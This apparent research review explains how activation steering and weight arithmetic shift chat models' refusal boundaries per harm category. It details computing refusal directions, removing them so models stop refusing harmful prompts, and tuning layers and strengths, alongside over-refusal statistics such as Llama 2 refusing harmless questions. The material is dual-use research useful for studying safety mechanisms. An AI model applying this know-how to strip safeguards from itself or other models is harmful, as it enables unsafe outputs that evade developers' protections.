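# Activation steering and weight arithmetic as training-free ways to adjust a language model's safety boundaries

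## Refusal, over-refusal and what it means to move a safety boundary

Activation steering and weight arithmetic change how a language model behaves without training it again. In activation steering, an operator adds a vector to the model's activations, the internal values it computes while generating text. In weight arithmetic, they add a vector to the model's weights, the stored numbers that define it. Researchers have applied both methods to refusal, and so to a chat model's safety boundary, which is the line between requests it answers and requests it declines. That line may lie in a different place for each kind of harm.

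### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Most of its refusals come from later training, which *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) divides into instruction tuning and preference optimisation. During instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including refusals of unsafe requests. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the other.

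*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) shows how developers can build such pairs. The model under training produces three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each benign one, plus one refusal forced by a system instruction. When the answers to a harmful prompt include both a natural refusal and an unsafe completion, the two form a pair, with the refusal as the chosen answer and the unsafe completion as the rejected one.

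The boundary this process produces is a tendency in the trained model, not a written rule, and it can depend on surface features of the training examples, such as particular words. When it does, the model refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on the 25 questions where only the setting, such as a sport or a video game, made a violent phrase safe. One of these asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty. The model fully refused 24 of the 25.

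Those figures are out of date. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and every model it was compared with answered at least 97% of the benign prompts in another test set, WildJailbreak. The two sets differ, so the numbers do not measure the size of the improvement.

Developers have also moved away from treating each request as a choice between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever help the model can safely give. A borderline request may then get a partial answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a related aim but uses steering. It leaves the refusal boundary where it is and steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

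### Why one boundary does not suit every deployer

A studio making a crime-themed game may want a model to write dialogue for characters who threaten, fight and kill, but still refuse hate speech, such as a storyline in which a character abuses another because of his religion. A general-purpose boundary may block the violent dialogue along with the hate speech. *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering* (Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses a crime-themed game as its motivating case, because indiscriminate blocking disrupts play and makes characters inconsistent.

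A game studio's real policy would be more specific than allowing violence and banning hate speech. In an example policy from *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2024), a game development firm allows threats, cursing and graphic fights, including blood and dead bodies, but excludes severed limbs. The paper also describes a manager who has to discuss discriminatory language in harassment training, and a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that may want stories without alcohol.

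The law varies by country too. Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany but often has constitutional protection in the United States. Models already reflect different choices about what to refuse. Of the more than 50 they tested, only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused requests for legal advice, whereas all but a few refused most requests involving harassment.

Deployers are allowed to move only part of the safety boundary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company ranks the instructions its models receive. Neither users nor developers can override a small set of hard rules, but they can override a larger set of defaults. The hard rules cover help with making a bomb, for example, while users who ask for playful insults can generally get them. The specification's October 2026 revision, announced in OpenAI's *An updated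 Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, keeps this division. The company sets the boundaries and developers direct their applications within them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A studio that runs a downloadable model on its own machines has no provider checking each change, so it has to set and enforce its own limits.

Within such limits, the studio might want fewer refusals of fictional violence and at least as many refusals of hate speech. It might also want to change how a refusal sounds, so that a gangster deflects a forbidden question in character instead of reciting a policy.

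### The parts of a model that an operator can change

A chat model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The Llama models that Ghosh and colleagues steered have 32 layers. The numbers a model computes for a particular text are called its activations. At each token position, they include the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to.

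The weights are the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on a smaller set of examples. An adapter is a small trained addition that leaves the original weights unchanged. The usual kind, a low-rank adapter (LoRA), stores its update as the product of two thin matrices, and an operator can scale or remove it. The system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation.

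| Where the operator intervenes | What changes | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions in the system prompt | Ordinary use of the model, including through a provider's interface |
| Activations | The internal vectors, while the model generates | The ability to read and alter internal computations ("white-box" access) |
| Weights | The stored numbers, by addition or subtraction | The model's weight files, and usually those of a related fine-tuned model |
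| Training | The weights or an adapter, learned from examples | Weight files, data and computing power, or a provider's fine-tuning service |

Prompts are the easiest of these to use and often the least precise. Röttger and colleagues tested Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which without a system prompt fully refused 0.8% of their harmless questions and complied with even the most unsafe requests. Adding a guardrail prompt reduced the unsafe answers but raised full refusals of harmless questions to 9.6%. Training gives more control but takes more work, and Ghosh and colleagues consider it impractical to retrain a model whenever a policy changes. Zhang and colleagues instead train a model once to follow a safety configuration, a written description in the system prompt of which content is allowed.

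A studio may be able to train an adapter for a model without being able to read its activations. For OpenAI's GPT models, for example, Zhang and colleagues could obtain only LoRA-based fine-tuning on example answers. Deployers who want to steer activations or add weight vectors therefore need a model with downloadable weights, or a provider willing to do it for them.

### What "training-free" covers

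A training-free method moves a model's safety boundary without retraining the model, but it can still need data and preparation. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed each steering direction as a difference in means, subtracting the average activation on 32 benign prompts from the average on 32 prompts that called for refusal. They used held-out prompts to choose the layer and token position. They also tried a small set of steering strengths and chose the smallest that produced at least 90% refusal on harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal below a chosen threshold. The settings did not carry over between models. The team steered Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 with a strength of 100, and Llama 3 8B at layer 16 with a strength of 2.5.

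Ghosh and colleagues used 1,500 samples for each harm category in one dataset, and for another they had GPT-4 write harmless counterparts to the harmful questions. In one variant, which relied partly on Meta's earlier safety training, they extracted vectors from the chat version of Llama 2 and used them to steer the version without that training.

Other methods need a fitted probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to detect, for example, whether a request concerns violence. Fitting it takes labelled examples and a short training run, but the language model itself doesn't change. Weight arithmetic depends on earlier fine-tuning, because a task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) required an additional fine-tuned copy of the model, because ordinary alignment changes helpfulness and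 safety together and a simple subtraction would have mixed the two.

The studio would avoid most of the computation that retraining requires, but it would still have to collect and label violent, hateful and harmless prompts, and set some aside to check the result.

### Measuring where the boundary lies

Two rates describe the boundary at its simplest:

- Refusal rate = harmful prompts refused ÷ all harmful prompts
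- Over-refusal rate = benign prompts refused ÷ all benign prompts

Neither the refusal rate on harmful prompts nor the over-refusal rate on benign ones means much alone, since a model that refuses everything scores 100% on both. Both rates also depend on the choice of prompts. Joad and colleagues assembled 200 prompts from four equal groups: harmful ones that the unmodified model refused, harmful ones that it answered, benign ones that it refused and benign ones that it answered. The unmodified model therefore starts at 50% on both rates. Results on such a set show how far an intervention moves the model, but the 50% over-refusal rate does not measure how often the model refuses ordinary users.

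Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that get a harmful answer. *Olmo 3* uses the inverse of this rate as "refusal accuracy", which is accurate only if every reply is either a refusal or a harmful answer. If a model gives safe partial answers, this measure counts them as refusals.

Studies need a rule for what counts as a refusal, and their rules differ. Xie and colleagues count a reply as fulfilment if it gives substantial help with the unsafe request, even if it apologises first. Röttger and colleagues keep a separate class for partial refusals. Automatic judges also make errors. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) found that, on 300 prompts and replies, a judge that matches fixed strings agreed with the human majority 56% of the time, against 90.7% for a prompted Llama 3 70B. A difference of a few points between studies with different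 judges is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

The same test sets and tools recur across the research:

- CatQA has 550 harmful questions, 50 in each of 11 categories; *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) lists the categories, which include malware, physical harm and tailored financial advice.
- BeaverTails, which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, introduced, has 333,963 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels and 14 harm categories.
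- CoCoNot extends beyond safety to requests that a model should decline for other reasons, such as missing information or an ability it lacks.
- SorryBench has 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories.
- XSTest adds to its 250 harmless questions 200 unsafe ones that closely resemble them.
- JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 benign ones on the same topics.
- WildGuard is a classifier that judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

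*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) judges whether a reply is harmful separately from whether it is a refusal, because a harm detector cannot tell a needless refusal from a correct answer. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), for example, both replies are harmless. On replies to XSTest prompts, WildGuard's refusal detection scored 92.8 on F1, which penalises both missed refusals and false alarms. A keyword list scored 71.0 and GPT-4 scored 98.1.

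### Category precision

An average refusal rate cannot tell the studio whether violence moved and hate speech stayed put. Category precision can. It is a working measure, with no standard benchmark behind it, and compares the change in the target category with the change in the others:

Category precision = target change ÷ (target change + average change in the other categories)

All changes are in percentage points. The score is zero unless the target moves in the intended direction. Changes in other categories count whether they go up or down, so a rise in one cannot cancel a fall in another. A score of 1 means only the target moved, and 0.5 means the other categories moved, on average, as far as the target.

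The invented figures below show refusal rates before and after two interventions, each meant to lower refusals of violent content.

| Category | Before | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (target) | 90% | 32% | 74% |
| Hate speech | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Fraud | 88% | 86% | 72% |
| Self-harm | 96% | 96% | 80% |
| Average refusal rate | 92% | 76% | 76% |
| Category precision | | 0.97 | 0.50 |

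Method A lowers refusals of violence by 58 points and refusals in the other three categories by 4, 2 and 0, an average of 2, which gives 58 ÷ (58 + 2), or 0.97. Method B lowers refusals in every category by 16 points. Averaged across all four categories, both methods lower refusals by 16 points. But with method B, the model still refuses about three-quarters of the violent scenes the studio needs, and it now answers 22% of hateful requests, up from 6%.

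The score should appear beside the underlying changes, because a method that moves the violence category by two points and leaves the others unchanged also scores 1. Over-refusal should have its own column, since all four categories here contain only prompts that a general-purpose test set labels harmful.

A low score can also come from the labels. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between their categories for hate speech and for discrimination, so a method that moves one will probably appear to move the other. Zhang and colleagues found that a GPT-4-based classifier matched human labels 65% of the time on the BeaverTails categories, and 83% with a shorter list whose definitions overlapped less. Some requests fit two categories however good the list is. If the studio's gangster threatens a rival with an ethnic slur, the line is both violent and hateful, and the studio has to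 decide which label takes precedence before it can count the model's answer as a success or a failure.

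## How a refusal direction is found and added to a model's activations

Activation steering is based on the assumption that a language model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*). If refusal is one of those concepts, moving the activations along its direction should make refusal more or less likely.

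Arditi and colleagues applied this idea to refusal in 2024 and argued that a single direction in the residual stream controls whether a chat model refuses. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless prompts, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. Most later work on steering refusal starts from their procedure, but some later findings complicate their conclusion. Joad and colleagues argue that refusal involves more than one direction, which leaves open whether each kind of harm has its own. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the tendency to refuse it.

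### Recording activations and subtracting the means

The procedure begins with two sets of prompts, usually harmful instructions and ordinary ones. The sets can be small. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, computed their vectors from 128 prompts of each kind and kept 32 of each for validation. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, used 180 and 100.

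For each prompt, researchers run the model and record the residual stream at a fixed token position, usually one of the tokens that the chat format adds between the user's message and the reply. According to Siu and colleagues, activations there contain less information about the subject of the request and reflect the computation that leads to the first word of the reply. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also computes a direction from activations averaged over the whole chain of thought.

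The refusal direction is then a difference in means:

r = mean(A) − mean(B)

Here A is the set of activations from prompts that call for refusal, and B is the contrasting set. To steer the model, an operator adds a multiple of r to the residual stream at a chosen layer, while the model reads the prompt and usually also while it writes the reply:

x′ = x + αr

Here x is the activation before steering, x′ is the activation afterwards, and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards refusal and a negative α pushes it away. The shift lasts only while the operator keeps applying it, unless they write the direction into the weights.

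### A worked example in two dimensions

A residual stream has thousands of numbers at each token position (3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B), but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (5, 6) for set A and (2, 2) for set B. Then r = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4), which has length 5.

A prompt's score is its position along r, which is (3a + 4b) ÷ 5 for an activation (a, b). The average score is 7.8 for set A and 2.8 for set B. Assume that the model refuses every prompt that scores above the midpoint, 5.3. Steering with α = +0.2 adds (0.6, 0.8) to each activation, which raises its score by 1, and steering with α = −0.2 lowers each score by 1.

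| Prompt | Activation | No steering | α = +0.2 | α = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmful request | (5, 6) | 7.8, refused | 8.8, refused | 6.8, refused |
| Harmful request near the line | (4.5, 4) | 5.9, refused | 6.9, refused | 4.9, answered |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | (4, 4) | 5.6, refused | 6.6, refused | 4.6, answered |
| Harmful request the model misses | (3, 3.5) | 4.6, answered | 5.6, refused | 3.6, answered |
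| "How do I shoot a portrait at night?" | (2, 4) | 4.4, answered | 5.4, refused | 3.4, answered |
| Typical harmless request | (2, 2) | 2.8, answered | 3.8, answered | 1.8, answered |

Without steering, the model wrongly refuses the Python question. Setting α to −0.2 moves that prompt from (4, 4) to (3.4, 3.2), and the model answers it. The same shift also makes the model answer a harmful request it had refused. Setting α to +0.2 makes the model refuse the harmful request it had wrongly answered, but it also makes the model refuse the harmless photography question.

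A smaller shift would work better here. With α = −0.1, the Python question falls to 5.1 and the harmful request to 5.4, so the model answers the first and still refuses the second. But if the harmful request had started at 5.5, below the Python question, no value of α would have produced this result, because steering moves every prompt by the same amount and so keeps them in the same order. Conditional steering avoids this limit by shifting only the prompts that meet a test.

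Real models have no explicit threshold, and the layers after the intervention respond in complicated ways. Even so, when Cheng and colleagues added the refusal vector, their three models refused between 97% and 100% of harmless prompts.

### How the contrast decides what the vector means

Subtracting the means leaves every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject matter as well as in how the model responds, so the resulting vector partly represents topics such as weapons and fraud, as well as refusal.

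Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much an accidental topic can distort a vector. They steered towards ten concepts from a general benchmark, using vectors computed from differences between averages. In one version of the data, about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. The resulting vector pointed largely towards that group, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). The steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for balanced data. Deleting the topic component raised it to 0.583. A refusal vector built from one narrow set of harmful prompts could be distorted in the same way, although the experiment did not test refusal.

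*ALTSTEER* uses harmful prompts on both sides of the contrast. Set A contains prompts that the unmodified model refuses, and set B contains prompts that it answers. Harmful content appears in both averages and should largely cancel, so what remains has more to do with refusing. The cancellation is unlikely to be complete. The prompts a model answers may be milder than the ones it refuses, or may come mostly from a few categories, and the vector would then pick up severity or topic again. A model with strong safety training may also answer too few harmful prompts to give a reliable average.

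The token position where activations are read also affects what the direction represents. In their post about the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues compare activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole formatted prompt. At the earlier position, activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful. At the later one, they cluster by whether the model will refuse, so a harmful request that the model is about to answer sits among the harmless ones.

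To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions were distinct, the team appended a question to each instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "No" or "Certainly". Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless prompt and a word that a refusal vector might promote. A reader of the post raised a similar objection, and the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words associated with refusal.

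If a deployer tries to reduce false refusals with a vector that encodes harmfulness, the vector could change how the model classifies a request as well as whether it answers. The game studio could lower that risk by balancing its two prompt sets by subject, with violent scenes in both, although Xenos and colleagues caution that hidden imbalances can remain after deliberate balancing.

### Choosing the layer

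Each combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate vector, so the last five token positions in a 32-layer model give 160 candidates. Researchers choose among them by testing their effects. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered at every layer with strengths of −1, 0 and +1 on held-out benign prompts, then used only the range of layers where the behaviour responded strongly.

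The selection rule that Arditi and colleagues used is fragile because it depends on recognising refusals from the first word of the reply. Siu and colleagues point out that a rule looking for "I" counts "I can do that!" as a refusal and misses "Here's why I cannot help". The rule also needs a new word list for each language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) compiled these lists by prompting the model in each language and collecting the opening words that were distinctive of its replies to harmful prompts.

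COSMIC chooses a vector without reading any replies. It first finds the 10% of layers where activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ most in direction. For each candidate vector, it then makes two comparisons at those layers:

- It adds the vector to harmless prompts and measures how closely their average activation comes to resemble that of unmodified harmful prompts.
- It removes the vector from harmful prompts and measures how closely they come to resemble unmodified harmless ones.

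COSMIC excludes late layers and any vector that changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much, then selects the remaining candidate with the highest total cosine similarity. On eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the selected vectors generally steered about as well as those picked by reading replies, though sometimes worse.

This advantage matters when a model refuses everything, because a method based on replies then has nothing to compare. Siu and colleagues tested six models with a system prompt that had this effect. When they applied it only to the validation prompts, COSMIC's choices were nearly as effective as before. When they also applied it to the prompts used to compute the vectors, some of the vectors stopped working. A good selection rule can find the best candidate vector, but it cannot restore a contrast that is missing from the data. Steering could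 make Qwen2.5 72B refuse 63% of harmless prompts in the first case and 1% in the second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was still 95% in the second case.

Layer choice also limits which concepts a vector can separate. *HARC* (2026) found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal only within a certain range of layers. In other layers, the two directions collapsed onto one axis, so even carefully chosen contrasting prompts would produce a vector that mixes them.

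### How the shift turns into a refusal

Cheng and colleagues traced what happens inside the model after the vector is added. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They treated each model as a network of connections between its components and ran it on the same text with and without steering. They then switched individual connections between their steered and unsteered values to estimate how much each contributed to the changed reply.

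Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, while the rest alone reproduced almost none. The team then compared the difference-in-means vector with two kinds of trained vector at the same layer, on the two smaller models. The vectors were not very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but they worked through largely the same connections, with an overlap of roughly 90% or more. The set found for one vector also accounted for most of the effect of another. Computing the vector in a more elaborate way may therefore change the mechanism less than one would expect.

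Much of the effect passes through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. An attention head determines which tokens to draw on and what to copy from them. Cheng and colleagues blocked the vector's influence on each step separately:

| Influence removed | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| Which tokens the heads draw on | 8.83% |
| What the heads copy, including indirect effects | 64.00% |
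| What the heads copy, direct effect of the vector only | 47.00% |
| Direct effect on the feed-forward blocks | 45.17% |

So a steered model mostly draws on the same words but carries different information forward from them. The vector's direct contribution to an attention head's output also points in the same direction for every prompt, and only its size varies. The two-dimensional example is reasonably accurate in that respect.

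The team could set about 85% of the vector's entries to zero on Gemma, 88% on Qwen and 96% on Llama while keeping most of its effect. However, they did not examine the feed-forward blocks closely, and they tested only the best layer for each model.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, examined which earlier components produce the refusal direction. Across four models with up to 24 billion parameters, intervening on 28% to 48% of the earlier components kept 88% to 101% of the full effect. The remaining components had almost no effect by themselves in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini, but they achieved about a third of the full effect in Qwen3 4B, which seems to have partial backups. The team chose each model's layer using the same test prompts on which it reported results. This may inflate the absolute success rates but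 matters less for comparisons between components.

### Calibrating the strength

The effect of a given strength α depends on the length of r and the size of the activations. In the two-dimensional example, r has length 5, so α = 0.2 moves each activation by 1. Many researchers first rescale r to length 1, in which case the same shift needs α = 1. The size of the activations differs between models and layers. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers models away from or towards flattering agreement with the user, tried strengths of up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations were smaller. Xenos and colleagues account for these differences by making each shift a fraction of the length of the activation it modifies.

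When r keeps its original length, α = 1 moves the average activation of set B exactly onto that of set A, but the model's behaviour may not change to match. In *COSMIC*, Siu and colleagues steered five models with weak or deliberately weakened safety behaviour back towards refusal. At α = 1, attack success rates fell by 10–20%, with little increase in false refusals. At α = 2 and α = 3, the results were erratic, and one version of Gemma 2 9B gave more harmful answers than without steering.

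Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain part of this mathematically. They analysed a simplified language model and checked the predictions on eleven real ones. For small strengths, the rise in the model's prediction error on ordinary text is approximately

ΔCE(α) ≈ cα²

where CE is cross-entropy, the standard measure of that error, and c cannot be negative. Any steering thus carries some cost to general performance, but a small dose is cheap: halving α cuts the cost to about a quarter. As the strength grows, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls. The peak comes at a different strength for each prompt, so a single setting is always a compromise.

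At very high strengths, αr is much larger than the original activation. The model rescales its activations before producing an output, so the result keeps the direction of r and almost nothing of the prompt. When the team steered models towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "ecstatic", whether or not they fit the sentence. A refusal vector at a comparable strength would probably produce fragments of refusals in response to any prompt.

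Experiments show the decline well before that extreme. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the intended trait intensified as steering strength first increased, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar loss of coherence on the newer Qwen3.6 27B when a fixed shift is too large. This can also distort safety scores, because gibberish in reply to a harmful request lowers the attack success rate without being a proper refusal. Li and colleagues gave their automatic judge a separate label for incomprehensible replies.

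Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest calibrating the steering strength in two steps. The operator first finds the highest strength at which the model still writes normally and responds to the prompt, then chooses the strength below it that produces most of the wanted behaviour while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tunes the strength on one half of the questions and tests on the other. It also compares each vector with ten random vectors at the same strength, because a large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes.

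Even a well-calibrated strength may not suit every kind of content. *Palette* (2026), a framework for relaxing safety limits for authorised users, measured how accurately two models responded across five harm domains as the strength increased. Accuracy mostly peaked or levelled off at a strength of around 2.5. At higher strengths, it fell for violence in both models but held steady or kept improving for hate and disinformation. The game studio could therefore find that a strength that works well for hate speech is too high for violence.

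## Whether different kinds of harm have separate refusal directions

The game studio wants a model to refuse fictional violence less often but hate speech as often as before. If the model had separate refusal directions for violence and hate speech, the studio could steer along the violence direction and leave the other alone. If all kinds of harm share a direction, a vector that changes how often the model refuses violence will tend to change how often it refuses hate speech too.

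Researchers can compare refusal vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match, or by steering with each one and counting the model's refusals. Joad and colleagues did both and found that the vectors pointed in very different directions but had only slightly different effects when used for steering.

### Directions for eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues built 11 sets of prompts from four datasets. Four sets came from SorryBench and cover hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Five came from CoCoNot. One covers safety, and the other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a person ("humanising" requests). WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts with safety labels, supplied a general safety set, and XSTest supplied the last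 one.

The team computed a difference-in-means direction for each set, with 32 prompts on each side, on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. On Gemma, the similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees). Sampling error does not explain these differences, because when the team recomputed a direction from fresh prompts of the same kind, the average similarity was at least 0.97 for each of the 11 kinds.

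Most of the low values come from comparing safety refusals with other refusals. The four SorryBench categories are much closer to each other:

| Gemma 2 9B | Hate speech | Help with crimes | Inappropriate topics | Professional advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with crimes | 0.92 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Professional advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1 |
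| Humanising requests | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

The relevant range for a deployer who wants to separate one harm from another is therefore 0.73 to 0.92, because the typical range of 0.4 to 0.6 describes refusal in general.

The choice of data may have raised those figures. All four SorryBench directions come from contrasting SorryBench prompts with benign prompts from WildGuardMix, so any difference in style between the two datasets affects all four. The directions for the two general safety sets, from WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, have a similarity of only 0.66, lower than that between hate speech and crime within SorryBench. Still, CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to the SorryBench directions than to CoCoNot's other directions, so the directions do not group by dataset alone.

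Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, found even less separation among 55 narrower kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They trained a linear probe for each kind on Llama 3.1 8B and treated the probe's weights as its direction. They then calculated how many dimensions the 55 directions occupy:

K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) ÷ (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

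The σ values measure how much of the set lies along each of its main axes, and τ is the share that the chosen dimensions must capture. With τ = 0.95, a single dimension was enough at every layer but one. If the directions all had the same length, their average similarity would be roughly 0.95.

This probably overstates the overlap. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts from the same ten harmless ones, so all 55 directions share whatever made those harmless prompts unusual. The probes also detect harmful content rather than refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the two separately.

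Two refusal directions with a high cosine similarity can still have separate components. Suppose the direction for hate speech is (5, 1) and the direction for crime is (5, −1). Their cosine similarity is 24 ÷ 26, or 0.92, the same as in the table. Subtracting the crime direction from the hate speech direction cancels the component they share and leaves (0, 2). Only tests of the model's behaviour can show whether such a difference is large enough to steer one category without the other.

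### The effect of steering along each direction

Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction and tested it on their balanced set of 200 prompts. On this set, the unmodified model has a refusal rate and an over-refusal rate of 50%. Each cell below gives the refusal rate, then the over-refusal rate.

| Direction added | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
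| Help with crimes | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 100% / 100% | 99% / 98% | 97% / 99% |
| Professional advice | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Humanising requests | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Almost every direction pushes both rates close to 100%, which makes the model useless. The direction for incomplete requests is weaker and has almost no effect on Qwen.

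Near 100%, though, two vectors with quite different effects would produce the same figures. The appendix gives results for Gemma at lower strengths, where differences have room to appear:

| Direction added | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 94% / 22% | 98% / 65% | 100% / 100% |
| Help with crimes | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 93% / 21% | 99% / 60% | 100% / 99% |
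| Professional advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Humanising requests | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% |
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% |

At strength 30, over-refusal ranges from 38% to 82% across the directions. Much of that spread arises because some directions have a stronger effect than others at the same strength. Steering along the humanising direction at strength 60 gives 100% refusal and 66% over-refusal, almost the same as the crime direction at strength 30. The hate speech and crime directions have nearly indistinguishable effects at every strength. On Llama at strength 1, all four SorryBench directions produce refusal rates of 56% to 60% and over-refusal rates of 30% to 33%.

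These lower-strength figures need caution. Unmodified Gemma should over-refuse half of the benign prompts, and adding a refusal vector should not reduce that rate, yet it is between 20% and 29% at strength 10. For Llama, the appendix lists unsteered rates of 44% and 26% instead of 50%. For the incomplete-request direction at strength 100 on Gemma, the main results list 92% and 94%, but the appendix lists 98% and 88%. Comparisons between directions at the same strength are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the unmodified model, and differences of a few points mean little.

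### How the model refuses

The directions differ more clearly in the wording of the refusals they produce. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along each direction on 25 harmful prompts and had a language model classify Gemma's reasons for refusing. With the humanising direction, every refusal cited the model's nature or inability to act. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear, and with the crime direction, 88% cited safety or ethics. When steered along the professional-advice direction and asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma added that it was not a lawyer.

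The effect is weaker on Llama, where the humanising direction most often produced safety refusals (48%). On all three models, each of the four SorryBench directions mainly produced safety refusals. The wording of the refusals differs between broad reasons for refusing, but not between hate speech and crime.

The team also checked whether the directions reflect the subject of the prompts rather than the reason for refusing. Every set of prompts covered many subjects, the largest being violence and weapons at 12% of the total. The team then had a language model rewrite the prompts behind some directions, keeping the subject but changing the kind of refusal each prompt invited. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities produced a direction that raised refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the other five rewrites had smaller effects of the intended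 kind, and two had none.

Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal directions mainly reflect why a model refuses. If they are right, violence, hate speech and fraud should have similar directions, because models refuse all three for safety reasons. This fits the high similarities within SorryBench and is discouraging for the studio.

### A shared core of features

To explain why different vectors have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a combination of a few features out of a large dictionary. Gemma's dictionary has 16,384 features at each layer they examined. For each of the 11 sets, they gave every feature a score:

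Score = share of refused harmful prompts that activate the feature − share of answered benign prompts that activate it

They then compared the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each set. Most appeared in many of the lists, and the team calls these a reusable core. The rest form a tail of features specific to a style or subject. Some respond to requests for harassment, for example, and others to requests to transcribe audio that the model cannot hear.

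The reported size of the core is wrong. The paper reports 878, 893 and 882 features common to all 11 lists at layers 9, 20 and 31, but it also reports pairs of lists that share only 787, 767 and 731 features at those layers. The core cannot be larger than the overlap between any two lists. The broader finding still holds, since any two lists share at least 73% of their features.

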